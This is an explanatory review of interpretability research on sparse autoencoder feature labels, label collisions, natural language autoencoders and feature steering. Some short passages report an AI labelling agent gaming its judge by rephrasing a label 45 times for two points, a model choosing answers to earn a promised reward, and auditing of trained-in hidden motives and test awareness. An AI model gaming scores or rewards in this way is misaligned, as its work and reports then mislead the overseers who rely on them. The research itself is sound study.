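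In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) randomised parts of the dictionary and left the language model unchanged. In one version, they fixed the features' directions at random values and trained only the activation rules. In another, they fixed at random values the weights that those rules apply to the activation vectors. In a third, "soft-frozen" version, the directions started at random values and could change only if their cosine similarity to those values stayed at 0.8 or above.

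The baselines did surprisingly well in tests on Gemma 2 2B, where labels scored 0.87 for a baseline and 0.90 for normal dictionaries. On a test of editing one fact without changing related ones, such as moving Paris to Japan but keeping its language French, the baseline scored 0.73 and normal dictionaries scored 0.72. Since a label describes when a feature is active, it can be accurate even if the feature's direction is close to random.

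However, the soft-frozen version, which produced the closest results on editing, still lets training change its random directions substantially. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can also have a similarity of 0.6 to a useful direction found in training, whereas two random directions in Gemma's 2,304-dimensional space typically have a similarity of about 0.02. With fully fixed directions, the editing score fell to between 0.57 and 0.62.

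The simulation by Korznikov and colleagues is stronger evidence because the true features were known. They built artificial activations from 3,200 features, some common and some rare, and trained four kinds of dictionary with exactly 3,200 entries each. All four explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, and TopK recovered 43%. Nearly all the recovered features were common ones. The researchers present their results as a criticism of the tests rather than a verdict on sparse autoencoders.

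Averages over features hide a further problem, which Zhang and Wang address by measuring each feature's share of the total activation:

ρᵢ(x) = fᵢ(x) / Σⱼ fⱼ(x)

Across the dictionaries tested, which have between 4,000 and 128,000 features, the ten most frequently active features supply a median of 7.8% of the activation on a given input, and in some dictionaries over 30%. If 95 of 100 labels score 0.9, and the other five score 0.6 but belong to features that supply half the activation, the plain average is 0.885, while the average weighted by activation is 0.75. This difference matters because the features with the largest shares tend to be harder to interpret. Frequent activity may make a feature easier to find again without making it easier to label.

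### The strong feature hypothesis

A disagreement about what features are supposed to be underlies these tests. In 2024, Lewis Smith, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, argued against what he called the strong feature hypothesis, the claim that everything a model computes consists of operations on a long list of directions, each with one meaning that people can understand. If that were true, researchers could in principle complete the list, label every item and check a model for dangerous ones. Smith accepts the weaker claim, supported by plenty of evidence, that models represent many things as directions.

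One of his objections is that the world doesn't come with a list of simple concepts. "Dog" could be one concept or a collection of breeds, and a large enough dictionary could keep splitting concepts until it had a feature for every training example. Another is that some directions may play a role in the computation but have no meaning in terms of the text, like a variable that counts passes through a loop. A labeller who looked only at texts would have little chance of describing such a direction.

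Smith also thinks that a feature's meaning depends on how the model uses it, so it may vary between circuits. In circuits for relative clauses in small Pythia models, he found features that seemed to represent whether the noun was singular or plural. The texts that activated these features most strongly suggested a narrower meaning. Both descriptions could be right, the first for the features' role in the circuit and the second for their strongest activations, but no single short label would give both.

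His last objection is that a system can know something without representing it anywhere. A chess program may prefer one move because it has searched thousands of continuations, even though there may be no part of the program that represents this reason. If a language model pursued a goal in this way, even a complete dictionary of its features would have none to label as that goal.

The usual reply is that a decomposition can be useful even if it isn't the only one possible. Paulo and Belrose recommend treating a dictionary as "a pragmatically useful decomposition", and Leask and colleagues advise trying several dictionary sizes and choosing the one that suits the task. Smith, who works on sparse autoencoders himself, doesn't reject this view. People also name things whose boundaries are set by convention, such as counties and constellations, and can make true statements about them.

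This reply is good for claims about a particular dictionary. If ablating feature 6510 changes a prediction, that result holds whatever other dictionaries contain. The reply is much weaker for claims about the model as a whole. Searching one dictionary can't establish that the model has no feature for X when a third of the features in a typical dictionary are missing from eight others.

### Matryoshka dictionaries and other repairs

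Some of these problems may be faults of current training methods. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) proposes training several dictionaries inside one another, like Russian dolls. The first block of features has to reconstruct the activation vector on its own, then the first two blocks together, and so on up to the whole dictionary. For each cut-off m, the reconstruction is

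x̂₍ₘ₎ = f₁(x)v₁ + … + fₘ(x)vₘ + b

and training reduces the error at every cut-off.

This pushes general features into the early blocks and increases the penalty for absorption. Suppose "starts with S" is in the first block and "short" is in the third. If the S feature doesn't activate on "short", the first block can't reconstruct that part of the vector, because the "short" feature isn't available until the third block. Leaving the S feature inactive saves activation in an ordinary dictionary, but here it adds to the reconstruction error. The method doesn't add this penalty when both features are in the same block.

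*Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) notes that Matryoshka training improves several benchmark results but doesn't guarantee the same features in different training runs. In Korznikov and colleagues' simulation, the Matryoshka dictionary was one of the three that recovered less than a tenth of the true features.

Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the features from many runs, removed near-duplicates and built a new dictionary from those that reappeared most often. After brief further training, the new dictionary reconstructed the model's activity almost as well as an ordinary one. Another team would be more likely to find the same features with this method, but it leaves out rare features that may be real, and the further training made some of the chosen features less stable.

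### When two dictionaries contain the same feature

A feature's index identifies it exactly, but only within one dictionary. A label can carry over to another dictionary, though it may be too vague to find the right feature there. In Paulo and Belrose's first two dictionaries, for example, feature 1817 in the first and feature 66 in the second have a similarity of 0.97, and their labels both describe adverbs of frequency, such as "often". Feature 1817 in the second dictionary is unrelated, but searching that dictionary for the label would probably find feature 66.

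Searching for a feature by its label can turn up the wrong one. The assigned match for the Supreme Court feature, number 12314, in the second dictionary has a similarity of only 0.10 and a label about characters inside longer words. A reader who searched that dictionary for "legal citations" might still find a feature and mistake it for the Supreme Court one. Even in the first dictionary, a reader could confuse it with feature 5888, which is for abbreviated places and institutions in legal citations.

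Matching labels are therefore weak evidence that two features are the same, and similar directions are stronger evidence. *PhysSAE* (2026), a study of networks that solve physics equations, compares its matches with those between two random dictionaries to show how much similarity arises by chance. For dictionaries like Paulo and Belrose's, the best of 32,768 random directions would have a similarity of only about 0.15, so a similarity of 0.7 is far above chance.

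But a cosine similarity of 0.7 is also far from identity, since it corresponds to an angle of about 45 degrees. Feature A could be 45 degrees from B, and B 45 degrees from C, with A and C at right angles. The rule would then count A as the same as B and B as the same as C, but A and C as unrelated. If A and C were both the same feature as B, they would have to be the same as each other. Passing the threshold therefore shows only that two features are similar, and a study that relies on it should report the actual similarity.

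The activation rules must also agree, because two features could push the model in the same direction in response to different texts. Ghosh and colleagues warn against the weaker test of checking only whether a feature's direction and activation rule both match it to the same partner. Both can pick the same partner even when neither is very similar to the partner's, because every other candidate is worse. A more direct test is to run both features on the same large set of texts, including likely exceptions such as "short", and compare which tokens activate them and how strongly.

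Researchers can also test whether two features are the same by replacing one with its supposed counterpart, much as Leask and colleagues swapped features between dictionaries, and checking whether the reconstruction and the model's predictions stay the same. If two features have nearly the same direction, respond to the same texts and pass this test, they meet nearly every condition we could set for calling them the same feature.

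The dictionaries also have to be independent. Paulo and Belrose learned that Google DeepMind had used the same random seed for every dictionary in Gemma Scope, its large public collection, so matches between those dictionaries may partly reflect a shared starting point. Even agreement between independent runs doesn't prove that a feature is a natural part of the model. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) calls such agreement a prerequisite for recovering any true set of features, since two runs that both found the true set would have to agree. But two runs could also agree because the training method makes the same mistake each time, as it might with the gap at "short".

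## Whether a description can pick out one feature or one activation

Better wording can't separate near-copies, but features with the same label often differ in ways the label leaves out. For example, in the collection that McCann analysed, annotators labelled many features "plural nouns" but added in optional notes that some were active in algebra, in scientific contexts or in several languages. Moving those notes into the labels would distinguish some of these features.

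Adding the notes to the labels would still leave most of the 593 features with a shared label sharing one, because only 70 of the 722 features have notes. Someone would have to write more specific labels for the rest, and would need a way to tell whether the new labels were specific enough.

### Testing a label against similar features

McCann's main proposal, discrimination scoring, tests a label on texts that activate the wrong feature. For a feature f, the procedure first finds the features that are most often active on the same texts. It measures the overlap by Jaccard similarity:

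overlap(f, g) = (texts that activate both) / (texts that activate at least one)

For each of these neighbours g, the procedure then draws pairs of texts. The first text in a pair, t⁺, activates f but not g, and the second, t⁻, activates g but not f. A judge who has only f's label estimates how likely each text is to activate f. The score is the share of pairs in which t⁺ gets the higher estimate, averaged over the neighbours:

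D(f) = average over g of P(J(t⁺) > J(t⁻))

Here J(t) is the judge's estimate for text t. A label that fits f and g equally well should score about 0.5, no matter how accurate it is.

The invented feature 4127 responds to plural nouns in scientific prose, and its nearest neighbour, also invented, responds to plural nouns in recipes. The last two columns give the judge's estimates for the two texts in each pair.

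| Activates only 4127 | Activates only the neighbour | Label: "plural nouns" | Label: "plural nouns in scientific text" |
|---|---|---|---|
| the enzymes bind | chop the onions | 0.95, 0.95 | 0.95, 0.05 |
| both vectors are orthogonal | beat the eggs | 0.90, 0.95 | 0.95, 0.05 |
| two samples were lost | rinse the lentils | 0.95, 0.90 | 0.80, 0.05 |
| mice in the control group | the yeasts release carbon dioxide | 0.90, 0.90 | 0.85, 0.90 |

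If a tie counts as half, the short label scores 2 out of 4, or 0.5. The longer one scores 3 out of 4, or 0.75, and fails only on a line from a bread recipe that could have come from a biology paper. (McCann's formula gives no credit for ties. A judge who gave every plural noun the same estimate would then score 0 with the short label, not the 0.5 that McCann expects.)

With the suggested eight neighbours and four pairs for each, the judge must assess 64 texts per feature. McCann estimates that this takes about 32 times as much work as a detection score. That estimate seems too high, since the detection test Paulo and colleagues used had 200 texts.

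A more serious problem is that the score is undefined when one feature is active only where the other is. Suppose f responds to ships of all kinds and g only to warships. No text activates g without activating f, so there is no t⁻ to draw. Such pairs of features should be common, because feature splitting tends to produce them, and the procedure is likely to select them. If f is active on 100 texts and g on 80 of the same 100, their overlap is 0.8, which would put g high on the list of neighbours. The two features in McCann's proof are active on exactly the same texts, so they have the highest possible overlap and no usable pairs of texts. A researcher who skipped the undefined cases could therefore give a good score to a dictionary full of near-copies.

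The research group EleutherAI had a similar difficulty in 2024 with a test it called "neighbors". EleutherAI took the counterexamples from features with similar directions, but the test did not fully account for features that are active together, so the group left the results in an appendix.

Even a perfect discrimination score would not show that a label is unique, because a ninth neighbour might also fit it, or that the label describes the feature well. For example, "laboratory work" would separate most of feature 4127's texts from recipes without mentioning plural nouns. McCann therefore proposes using the score alongside detection, and acknowledges that it depends on how one chooses the neighbours. The paper doesn't report results from using a judge to compute either of its new scores for a real feature.

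### Dividing by the size of the cluster

The other score, collision-adjusted detection, needs no new judgements. It divides a label's detection score by the number of features that have the label:

adjusted score = detection score / cluster size

A "plural nouns" feature with a detection score of 0.95 would fall to 0.95/101, or about 0.009.

This penalty is easy to evade. Rewording the 101 labels as "plural nouns", "nouns in the plural", "plural noun forms" and so on would restore each feature's 0.95 without helping readers tell the features apart. A version that grouped labels by meaning, as He and colleagues did when they measured semantic collision, would be harder to evade.

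The penalty is also disproportionate. On a test with equal numbers of active and inactive texts, guessing scores 0.5, and a nonsense label would keep that score if no other feature had it. An accurate label that scores 0.95 would drop to 0.475 if a second feature shared it, even though it narrows the whole dictionary down to two candidates. The formula penalizes harmless repetition too, such as when features in several layers share a label because they carry the same information.

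### Closer counterexamples and more specific labels

Making the ordinary test harder can also improve labels. Detection tests often favour broad labels because, as Zhang and Wang note, the scores depend too heavily on recall, the share of a feature's active texts that the label covers. Suppose the cruise-ship feature is labelled "ships" and tested on 100 active and 100 random inactive texts. If only one of the inactive texts is about another kind of ship, the label scores 0.995. If all 100 inactive texts were instead about ferries and warships, it would score 0.5.

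*Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations* introduced a test with closely matched counterexamples of this kind. McCann distinguishes the test from discrimination scoring because its counterexamples don't come from any particular feature. The difference may be small in practice, since text that closely resembles a feature's examples without activating it will often activate a neighbouring feature. The paper also gives labels a structured format, in which the label for a polysemantic feature can have more than one component, and refines them step by step. Both changes improved the labels.

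Close counterexamples can also show that a label describes the wrong thing. *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models* (2026) uses them to test features that seem to represent reasoning. Worked solutions tend to contain stock phrases like "let us reason step by step", so a feature that responded only to those phrases would look like a reasoning feature on ordinary examples. The paper argues that sparsity encourages such features, because capturing a fixed verbal cue takes fewer features than capturing varied reasoning. Describing reasoning at more length and with more care would not improve the label for such a feature.

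SAEExplainer, by He and colleagues, shows how much more specific a label can become when the labeller gets feedback from the feature's activations. The table shows the labels for one feature in Llama 3.1 8B over the course of training. A language model wrote ten sentences from each label, and the last column counts those that brought the feature to at least half its highest recorded activation.

| Stage of training | Label (shortened) | Sentences that activated the feature |
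|---|---|---|
| Imitating existing labels | naval ships and their specifications | 0 of 10 |
| After one round of feedback | shipbuilding and naval history, especially ship classes and their fates | 8 of 10 |
| After two rounds | shipbuilding and commissioning, especially for the Royal Navy, including cancellations | 10 of 10 |

Another example is feature 1943 in layer 31 of Gemma 2 9B. Its Neuronpedia label is about coding syntax and web development, but a sentence about an HTML button, written to fit that label, did not activate the feature. SAEExplainer's label names the programming language Dart and several parts of its standard library. A sentence written from this label produced an activation of 135.5, higher than the recorded maximum of 80.6.

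In the third case, GPT-5 had labelled a Llama feature as third-person singular verbs ending in "-s", but a sentence with "checks", "signs" and "sends" did not activate it. According to SAEExplainer, the feature responds to film titles that contain the word "Hates", and a sentence with three such titles gave an activation of 12.4, about four times the recorded maximum. He and colleagues treat GPT-5's label as a false abstraction. But "hates" is a third-person singular verb ending in "-s", so the label may well have been true of every example GPT-5 was given. The label is too broad, because it also fits thousands of verbs that don't activate the feature.

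The new label could also be too narrow. All three uses of "Hates" in the test sentence are in film titles, so the sentence can't show whether the titles matter. A sentence about a man who hates Mondays could test this. The training method encourages this kind of error because it rewards a label for the single highest activation that its sentences produce, so a label that names only the strongest trigger can score very well. When He and colleagues had SAEExplainer choose its training examples from ten candidate labels per feature instead of two, more of the labels' sentences activated the features, but the labels became a worse guide to the features' effects on the model's output. They suggest that selecting for high activation narrows a label's meaning.

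Still, the extra detail helps people. Three annotators each judged 50 features, reading a label and deciding which of two similar texts activated the feature. On average, they were right 31 times with Neuronpedia's default labels, 40.7 times with labels by Claude and 43.7 times with SAEExplainer's. Guessing would give 25. This test is fairly close to discrimination scoring with human judges, and the results are good evidence that much of the vagueness in standard labels comes from the labeller. They don't show that more effort would remove the remaining vagueness. In the middle layer that He and colleagues tested in the larger Gemma 2 27B, SAEExplainer's labels did better than all the alternatives, but only 27% of the sentences written from them activated the right feature.

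### Features that ignore some of their own kind

For some features, the trouble may lie in the feature and not the label. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, tested this without using labels at all. They gave a language model 15 short texts that activate a feature and asked it for ten new texts of the same kind. A feature's sensitivity is the share of the new texts that activate it. If the examples are all about watermelons, for instance, a sensitive feature should be active on new sentences about watermelons too. (In early trials, adding an automated label to the request made the new texts less likely to activate the feature, apparently because the labels were too general.)

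The 1,347 features whose labels scored at least 0.9 came from a dictionary of about a million features for Gemma 2 2B. Most were active on more than half of the new texts, but 82 were active on half or fewer, including 23 that were active on a fifth or fewer.

The researchers also checked whether the model had simply written poor imitations. People compared the texts that failed to activate a feature with the feature's real examples, without knowing which kind of text they were looking at. They rated 79% of the failures indistinguishable from the examples, compared with 83% of the texts that did activate the feature, and they rated only 1 of the 62 failures unrelated.

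If people can't tell the texts that activate a feature from the texts that don't, they are unlikely to write a description that separates them. Suppose one feature is active on a seemingly arbitrary 60% of sentences about watermelons and a second feature on the other 40%. "Watermelons" would be the natural label for both, and a reader could study the examples for a long time without finding a better one. Low sensitivity may sometimes have a cause that people can describe, though. For example, adding "except 'short'" would repair the label of the absorbed feature that responds to words starting with S, although it took an experiment to find that exception.

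The problem is worse in larger dictionaries. Average sensitivity fell from 0.92–0.94 in dictionaries of 65,000 features to 0.85–0.87 in dictionaries of a million, and Matryoshka dictionaries showed the same decline. The figures for large dictionaries may be too high, because Tian and colleagues excluded rare features and those that need a long context, which together made up 79% of the features they sampled at the largest size.

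*Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* questions whether an interpretable feature needs a description. In it, Paulo and Belrose count a feature as interpretable if a person can grasp its meaning intuitively and so recognise which texts activate it. They took a test on 56 features of a small language model, in which they had to find the one text out of five that did not activate the feature. They found it 65% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing, and 78% of the time when the other four texts were among the feature's strongest activations.

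This suggests that we could also refer to a feature by showing examples of it, as one might teach somebody a colour. But examples can be as ambiguous as words. In this test, the intruder came from texts that activate some other feature, and most other features are unrelated to the one in question. The test could show that examples single out a feature only if the intruder came from texts that activate its closest neighbour.

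The choice of examples also matters. In a variant of the test, all five texts activated the same feature, four very strongly and one very weakly. A language model picked out the weak one 51% of the time. So texts that activate a feature weakly can differ noticeably from those that activate it strongly, and a single description may have to cover both.

### When careful labels score worse

Parkhamchuk and Payne ran into this problem when they tried to improve Delphi, the open-source pipeline that Paulo and colleagues built. They first checked Delphi's labels for 50 features of Gemma 2 2B by hand and judged 19 of them faulty. Seven were too broad or too narrow, seven left out that the feature was mainly about what the model would write next, two were wrong and three were hard to read. Longer labels were not always better. One listed days of the week and ranges of times in 89 words, while the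 researchers used 14 to describe the dates and times in formal announcements of events.

They then built an AI agent that could propose a label, write sentences to test it, change the feature's activation and revise the label. They compared its labels for 27 features with Delphi's and with those of human interpretability experts, who had similar tools. The average in the table combines the detection score with two related scores.

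| Source of the labels | Detection (%) | Average of three scores (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 58.0 | 67.6 |
| Agent | 80.9 | 81.6 |
| Delphi | 85.1 | 83.8 |

The post's summary compares the experts' score on detection alone, 58%, with the other methods' averages of 82% and 84%. The experts' own average was about 14 to 16 points lower than the other two, and they had the best label for only one feature.

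Parkhamchuk and Payne suggest that the scores may have a ceiling because many features have no clean one-sentence description, though they call their evidence for this weak. In their clearest example, a feature responds to the phrase "so far". The experts labeled it as active on "so" or "thus" in "so far" or "thus far", and on "to" in "to date", and their label scored 59%. Delphi's label, "The phrase 'so far'", scored 97.5%. A simple description predicts this feature's activity well, so a ceiling can't explain the experts' lower score. More likely, the judge had trouble applying a label with so many conditions. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, did all the judging, and a stronger model might have done better.

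The agent also tailored its labels to the judge's scoring. On one feature, it stopped investigating and rephrased its label 45 times to try to gain two more percentage points. A simple script that tried several styles of label and kept the highest-scoring one beat both the agent and Delphi. Better labels may not raise scores much on this test anyway, since Korznikov and colleagues found that partly random dictionaries score nearly as well as normal ones.

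The variation in scores between features is somewhat better evidence for a ceiling. The best label from any source averaged 91.6% for features that got at least half of their total activation from a single token, and 76.7% for features where no token supplied more than a tenth. Each group had only five features, but this is the pattern one would expect if some features are harder to describe than others.

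The experts had tried to cover the weak activations, which make up over 98% of the total and look much noisier than the strong ones. Their labels may therefore be more accurate, as Parkhamchuk and Payne believe, but less useful to a reader. A description that picks out exactly one feature might need so many qualifications that nobody could apply it, in which case the feature index would be a better name.

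### Describing a whole activation

All these methods start with a dictionary and look for words to fit its features. Natural language autoencoders, which Anthropic introduced in May 2026, dispense with the dictionary and describe a whole activation vector in ordinary English. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, start with two copies of the model they want to study. The first, the verbalizer, receives an activation vector h in the place where it would normally receive a token, and writes a description z of up to about 500 tokens. The second, the reconstructor, reads only z and produces a vector AR(z). Training adjusts both to reduce the average squared distance between the original vector and the rebuilt one:

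L = average of ‖h − AR(z)‖²

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement, with a higher reward for descriptions that lead to a smaller error.

This objective doesn't require z to be readable. In early experiments, some verbalizers began producing garbled text while reconstruction continued to improve. The researchers therefore first train both copies on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which was prompted to imagine what a language model would be thinking about at a given point in a text. They then use a penalty to keep the verbalizer's style from changing too much. The resulting descriptions seem to convey information through their ordinary meaning, because paraphrasing them or translating them into French makes reconstruction only slightly worse.

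The measure of success is the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − L / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h̄ is the average activation. If activations lie at an average squared distance of 1 from h̄, and the rebuilt vectors have an average squared error of 0.3, the FVE is 0.7. The three autoencoders that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained on Claude models had FVEs between 0.3 and 0.4 after the initial training on summaries, and later reached between 0.6 and 0.8.

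These descriptions avoid the usual cause of collisions, since 500 tokens leave room for far more detail than a three-word label. But the verbalizer writes a new description for each activation, whereas a feature's label is supposed to hold whenever the feature is active, in any text. Each description therefore applies to the model's state at one token, not to a recurring part of the model. If "rabbit" appears in the descriptions of two activations, there is no feature index for checking whether it means the same thing in both.

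An FVE of 0.7 also doesn't show that each description fits only one activation. It is an average, and the descriptions of activations at two adjacent tokens might be so alike that the reconstructor returns almost the same vector for both. A direct test would rebuild a vector from its description and check whether the nearest of, say, 10,000 real activations is the one the verbalizer described.

### Changing a rabbit into a mouse

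Words in these descriptions can correspond to something that affects the model's behaviour. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model ended the second line with "rabbit". The description at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, mentioned a rabbit several times.

The researchers edited this description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They ran the original and edited versions through the reconstructor and subtracted one result from the other:

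Δ = AR(edited description) − AR(original description)

They then added this direction to the model's activation at the line break. When the added direction was strong enough, the model no longer wrote "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The method worked about half the time, and some of the lines were odd, such as one about "a mouse in a house of a cat". Replacing the whole activation with the vector rebuilt from the edited text had no effect on this model, but it worked on Claude Haiku 3.5 with an autoencoder for a different layer.

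The experiment gives something like a feature direction for a phrase in a description. The rest of the description was less reliable and included quotations that were not in the prompt. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that such false details are common in general. For a text about Korean historical records, for instance, the description named the Joseon Wangjo Sillok, a chronicle the text did not mention. Statements were more often right when they concerned the general theme rather than specifics, and when they recurred at several tokens rather than appearing once. The rate of false statements stayed roughly flat during training even as reconstruction improved.

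The researchers deleted statements one at a time to test whether false ones contribute less to rebuilding the activation, which would let the reconstructor expose them. On average, deleting a true statement increased the error more than deleting a false one, but the results were so noisy that the researchers consider the reconstructor only a weak check on any single statement. Deleting a false statement related to the topic also increased the error more than deleting an unrelated one. So the mention of a chronicle that isn't in the text can help to recover the activation, presumably because it points the reconstructor towards Korean dynastic history.

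### Identifying without explaining

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that the training objective should lead us to expect this. Reconstruction tests whether a description contains enough information to recover an activation, but it doesn't test whether the description is faithful, meaning that it correctly describes the activation's role in producing the output.

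Their example is a description with two clauses. The first identifies a state by the words it is active on, such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", and the second characterises it as the model's decision to soften bad news. If the first clause already gives the reconstructor everything it can use, deleting the second would not change the score. Replacing the second with a false clause, such as that the model is estimating the reader's social class, would not change the score either, unless the new words happened to move the rebuilt vector. The score depends only on how close the rebuilt vector is to the original, so it doesn't measure whether the description explains the state correctly, or at all. Changing the state and watching the model's output could separate the true explanation from the false one, because they predict different results.

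A description can also be true but fail to explain. When a model is asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the intermediate step is "Texas". "The state where Dallas is" and "the Lone Star State" both refer to Texas, but only the first hints at how the model got there. Šekrst and Geld imagine a reconstructor that recovers only what the two phrases have in common, so both score the same. They compare this with Frege's distinction between what an expression refers to and how it presents that referent, and with Kripke's point that a description can fix what a word refers to without giving its meaning.

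In the rabbit experiment, changing the words of a description changed what the model wrote, which seems to be a counterexample. Šekrst and Geld accept that the words have an influence, but say they have it because "rabbit" and "mouse" pick out different regions of activation space. The evidence that the region plays a part in planning the rhyme came from steering the model, not from the reconstruction score. A word that picked out the same region but described it wrongly would have scored just as well.

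This failure is the reverse of McCann's. The label "plural nouns" may be true of a feature but also fit 100 others, whereas the text from an autoencoder may lead to the right activation and still be false of it. In a similar example from Donnellan, an onlooker in court says "Smith's murderer" and everybody looks at Jones, who is innocent. The description picks out Jones, but that isn't evidence that he killed Smith.

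The central argument seems right, but it has two weak points. First, Šekrst and Geld assume that the descriptions identify activations, which an average FVE of 0.6 to 0.8 doesn't establish. Second, a characterising clause will rarely have as little effect on the reconstruction as the one in their example. If the verbalizer writes "softening bad news" for many activations that have something in common, the reconstructor will learn to use the phrase, and deleting it will increase the error. Šekrst and Geld allow for this, and it doesn't make the score a valid test of explanations, because the activations might have nothing in common except polite vocabulary. A good reconstruction would then show that the phrase correlates with some component of the activation, which is about as much as a detection score shows for a feature's label.

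Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend reading the descriptions for recurring themes and confirming any hypothesis by other methods, as they did in their case studies, rather than treating reconstruction as proof. They also found that auditing agents were better at tracing a hidden motive that other researchers had trained into a model when they had an autoencoder. Šekrst and Geld reply that confirmation is hardest to get where people most want it. For example, when a description suggests that the model believes it is being tested, nobody can observe the belief. Researchers can make a prompt more realistic and check that such descriptions become rarer, but the same thing would happen if the underlying state merely registered how artificial the prompt was.

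They therefore propose that reports print the identifying and characterising parts of a description separately, and mark the second as a hypothesis until someone has tested it on the model. They would also publish the rate of false statements about the input text, which anyone can check, and treat it as the lowest plausible error rate for statements about the model's reasoning. The test could reuse the method from the rabbit experiment, with a researcher editing only the characterising clause and rebuilding the vector. If the vector changes, the researcher can steer the model with the difference between the two versions and see whether it behaves as the clause predicts. Otherwise, the score gives the clause no support.

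In another such test, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, after telling it in a system prompt that even numbers would earn a reward. The model nearly always gave an even number, though this behaviour was fragile and the researchers had difficulty reproducing it through the public version of the model. When they changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and steered with the difference, the model gave odd numbers much more often, and more often than when steered with a random direction. They take this as evidence that the description had captured a belief about the reward. Šekrst and Geld point out that the state could equally be a representation of the instructions or a disposition to produce a certain kind of output, since the steering would have had the same effect on the model's answers in either case.

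## What a label tells us about the effect of steering

Researchers usually label a feature after reading texts on which it is active. A label such as "baseball" can describe those texts accurately and still be a poor guide to how the model's writing will change when researchers steer it with that feature.

### Two kinds of steering vector

The usual way to steer with a feature is to add its direction to the model's activation vector:

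x′ = x + α mᵢ vᵢ

Here vᵢ is the direction of feature i, mᵢ is the feature's highest recorded activation, and α is a strength the researcher chooses. The label describes when the feature is active, but the feature's activation rule (wᵢ and cᵢ) doesn't appear in the formula. Training does link the rule to the direction, because it adjusts the rule so that the feature is active where adding vᵢ improves the reconstruction. So if the feature is active on baseball texts, vᵢ is likely to be part of the model's activity on those texts. But this doesn't determine what the later layers do when the researcher adds more of vᵢ.

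The other kind of steering vector needs no dictionary. Researchers collect two sets of examples and subtract the average activations:

w = (average activation on positive examples) − (average activation on negative examples)

They then steer with x′ = x + αw. They name w according to how they chose the examples, so if the positive examples are about baseball, they call w "the baseball direction".

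That name describes only the difference the researchers intended. In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) computed such vectors from 72 positive and 72 negative responses per concept. GPT-4o-mini wrote the positive responses, and the Gemma model to be steered wrote the negative ones. Each vector could therefore include whatever distinguishes GPT-4o-mini's prose from Gemma's, as well as the named concept.

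Collision makes it unclear which feature direction to steer with, because ten features labelled "baseball" give ten directions. A difference vector avoids this problem because it isn't chosen from a dictionary by its label. Anyone with the model and the examples can recompute it.

But it may be wrong to call it "the" baseball direction, because several directions can in principle produce the same behaviour. Suppose the later layers are unaffected by some direction u. Then steering with w or with w + u has exactly the same effect, and if u is as long as w and at right angles to it, the two vectors are 45 degrees apart. We can't tell from the behaviour alone which of them we have. Only experiments can settle how far apart two effective directions can be when the difference between them does affect the later layers.

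### Responding to a concept and promoting it

Two features may share the label "baseball" because one is active on the word "baseball" and the other is active just before the model writes about baseball. The excerpts for both would be full of baseball, so a labeller could easily miss the difference. (Several of the faulty labels that Parkhamchuk and Payne found had missed it.)

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, call these input features and output features, and score every feature on both roles. They first use the logit lens, which multiplies a feature's direction by the model's output weights, to find the 20 tokens the feature would promote most if it acted on the output directly. The input score is the fraction of the feature's most strongly activating tokens that are among those 20.

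For the output score, they give the model the neutral prompt "In my experience," and amplify the feature. They then find the token on the list that is now the most likely to come next, and calculate

P = (1 − r/V) × p

where p is that token's probability, r is its rank among all possible next tokens, and V is the size of the vocabulary. The output score is P with the feature amplified minus P without it.

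Suppose V is 100,000 and both baseball features have "baseball" on their lists. Amplifying one makes "baseball" the most likely next token, with a probability of 0.6, so P is almost exactly 0.6. Amplifying the other leaves "baseball" in 5,000th place with a probability of 0.00001, so P is about 0.00001. The rank hardly matters here, because any token with a substantial probability ranks near the top. In practice, the output score measures how much amplifying a feature raises the probability of the tokens on its list.

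Feature 9508 in layer 8 of a Gemma model has an input score of 0.82 and an output score near zero. It is active on forms of the word "primary". Steering with it at moderate strengths had little effect on the continuation of "She saw a", and at a high strength the model wrote "school" repeatedly, as if the previous word were "primary". Feature 8827 in layer 22 has an output score of 0.81 and an input score of zero, and steering with it made the model write about a girl whose hair was a mess.

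The label "the word 'primary'" therefore does give some information about the effect of steering, but a reader has to consider what usually follows the word. The same is true of the labels of some features that score well on both measures. For example, steering with a feature whose top tokens are forms of "contact" made the model write about lenses.

Arad and colleagues scored 100 features from every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. Features in the first half of each model tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero, while those in the last third showed the reverse. Few features scored highly on both. Many in the middle layers scored low on both, but they may still respond to particular inputs. The input score only counts exact matches between tokens, so a feature that is active on "Yankees" and "home run" and promotes "baseball" would have an input score of zero.

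The output score doesn't use the label either, so it can show that a feature has a strong and direct effect, but not whether the label describes that effect.

### An early test by intervention

Researchers had doubts about labels and effects before they began labelling features. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested the explanations GPT-4 wrote for 300 neurons in GPT-2 XL, sampled from those with the best scores. On new sentences, the neurons were active on 64% of the strings that fitted their explanations, and only half of the strings that activated the neurons fitted the explanations.

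The team then tested whether the neurons had the role in the computation that their explanations suggested. For example, the model completes "The year after 2023 is" with 2024. To test a neuron explained as "years", the researchers run that prompt but give the neuron the value it has on "The year after 2000 is". If the neuron represents the year, the model should answer 2001.

Swapping a single neuron never changed the model's behaviour in this way on any task tried, so the researchers swapped larger and larger groups. Except when the explanations were about numbers, neurons chosen by their explanations had no more effect on most tasks than neurons chosen at random. Neurons whose measured activity followed the concept had far more effect than either group, and in the first layer the best fifth of them accounted for 80% of the effect.

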